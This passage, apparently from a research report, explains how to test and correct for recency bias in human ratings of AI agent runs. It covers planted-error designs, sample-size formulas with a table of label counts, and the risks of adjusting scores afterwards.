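Researchers should copy mistakes from real runs where they can, because injected errors can differ in type from real ones. Hu and colleagues found that planning and perception accounted for 57.3% of root causes in real failures, whereas 71.2% of the errors in GUI-Reflection, a training set with injected errors, were execution errors, such as invalid clicks. A test with only planted misclicks would show little about how raters weigh a bad plan.

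### How many labels the test needs

The number of labels needed in each group depends on the size of the shift and on how much scores vary:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / shift²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real shift (80% power). Suppose scores have a standard deviation (SD) of 1.2 points and the researcher wants to detect a shift of 0.3. Then n is 2 × 7.85 × 1.44 / 0.09, or about 250 labels per group. The early and late versions together need about 500 labels, which would take about 290 hours at 35 minutes each. The version without the error would need additional labels beyond these 500.

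Other goals can need far fewer labels, or far more.

| What the researcher wants to detect | Labels per group | Groups | Total labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shift of 0.6 points | 63 | 2 | 126 |
| A shift of 0.3 points | 250 | 2 | 500 |
| A shift of 0.15 points | 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 |
| A change in the pass rate from 50% to 62% | 265 | 2 | 530 |
| That a new procedure removes a shift of 0.3 | 500 | 4 | 2,000 |
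| That a new procedure halves a shift of 0.3 | 2,000 | 4 | 8,000 |

The last two rows need four groups because the researcher must compare the early and late versions under both the old and the new procedure. Testing a remedy therefore takes many more labels than finding an order effect. Even with 250 labels per group, the margin of error for the shift is about 0.2 points.

The formula assumes independent labels, so 250 labels from five people would not be enough. A study can use fewer labels if each rater judges the early-error version of one run and the late-error version of another, which cancels out differences in how strict raters are. If two scores from the same rater have a correlation of 0.3, about 176 raters giving two scores each would be enough, or 352 labels. The researcher should also plant errors in many different runs, because a result from a single run could reflect something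 unusual about that run.

### Correcting labels afterwards

A team could also keep the rating procedure and adjust the scores afterward. Suppose the planted-error test shows that a certain mistake lowers the score by 0.4 points in the first phase and by 0.7 in the last. The average is 0.55, so the team would subtract 0.15 from runs with this mistake in the first phase and add 0.15 to runs with it in the last. Testing the mistake in every phase would give a position weight and an adjustment for each phase.

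The adjustment is easy to apply but carries over any error in the estimate. With 250 labels per group, a measured shift of 0.3 could plausibly come from a true shift of 0.1. Correcting by 0.3 would then create a bias of 0.2 in the opposite direction, twice as large as the original.

A single correction also treats all raters alike. If a third of them had a shift of 0.9 and the others had none, the average would still be 0.3. Correcting everyone by 0.3 would leave most of the bias in the first group and introduce bias in the second. Sarnoff's participants differed in roughly this way.

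The greatest risk of correcting for recency is that the correction will remove sound judgments. A late error can deserve a heavier penalty because the agent has less time to repair it, and the correction would remove part of that penalty as if it were bias. The planted errors had equal consequences by design, so the estimated weights apply only to mistakes whose consequences do not depend on position.

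Brown and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they tried simple ways to make model judges resist the reviewer's note. The measures prevented some of the harm from false notes but also lost some of the corrections that accurate notes would have produced.

Correcting the labels may not be enough when developers use them for training, because the learning algorithm can also weight steps by position. Kharyal and colleagues represent a run's value as a discounted sum of rewards, which gives later steps less weight. With a discount of 0.99 per step, for example, a reward at step 60 counts 55% as much as the same reward at step 1. Labels from raters who show recency would conflict with this weighting, and the algorithm could credit the wrong steps.

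A team that corrects its labels should also store the original scores, so that others can undo the adjustment if a later test gives different weights. Or it could use the weights only to choose which runs to send to a second rater, such as those whose pass or fail label the correction would change. That would add rating time for a small share of runs, but a person would still make each decision.
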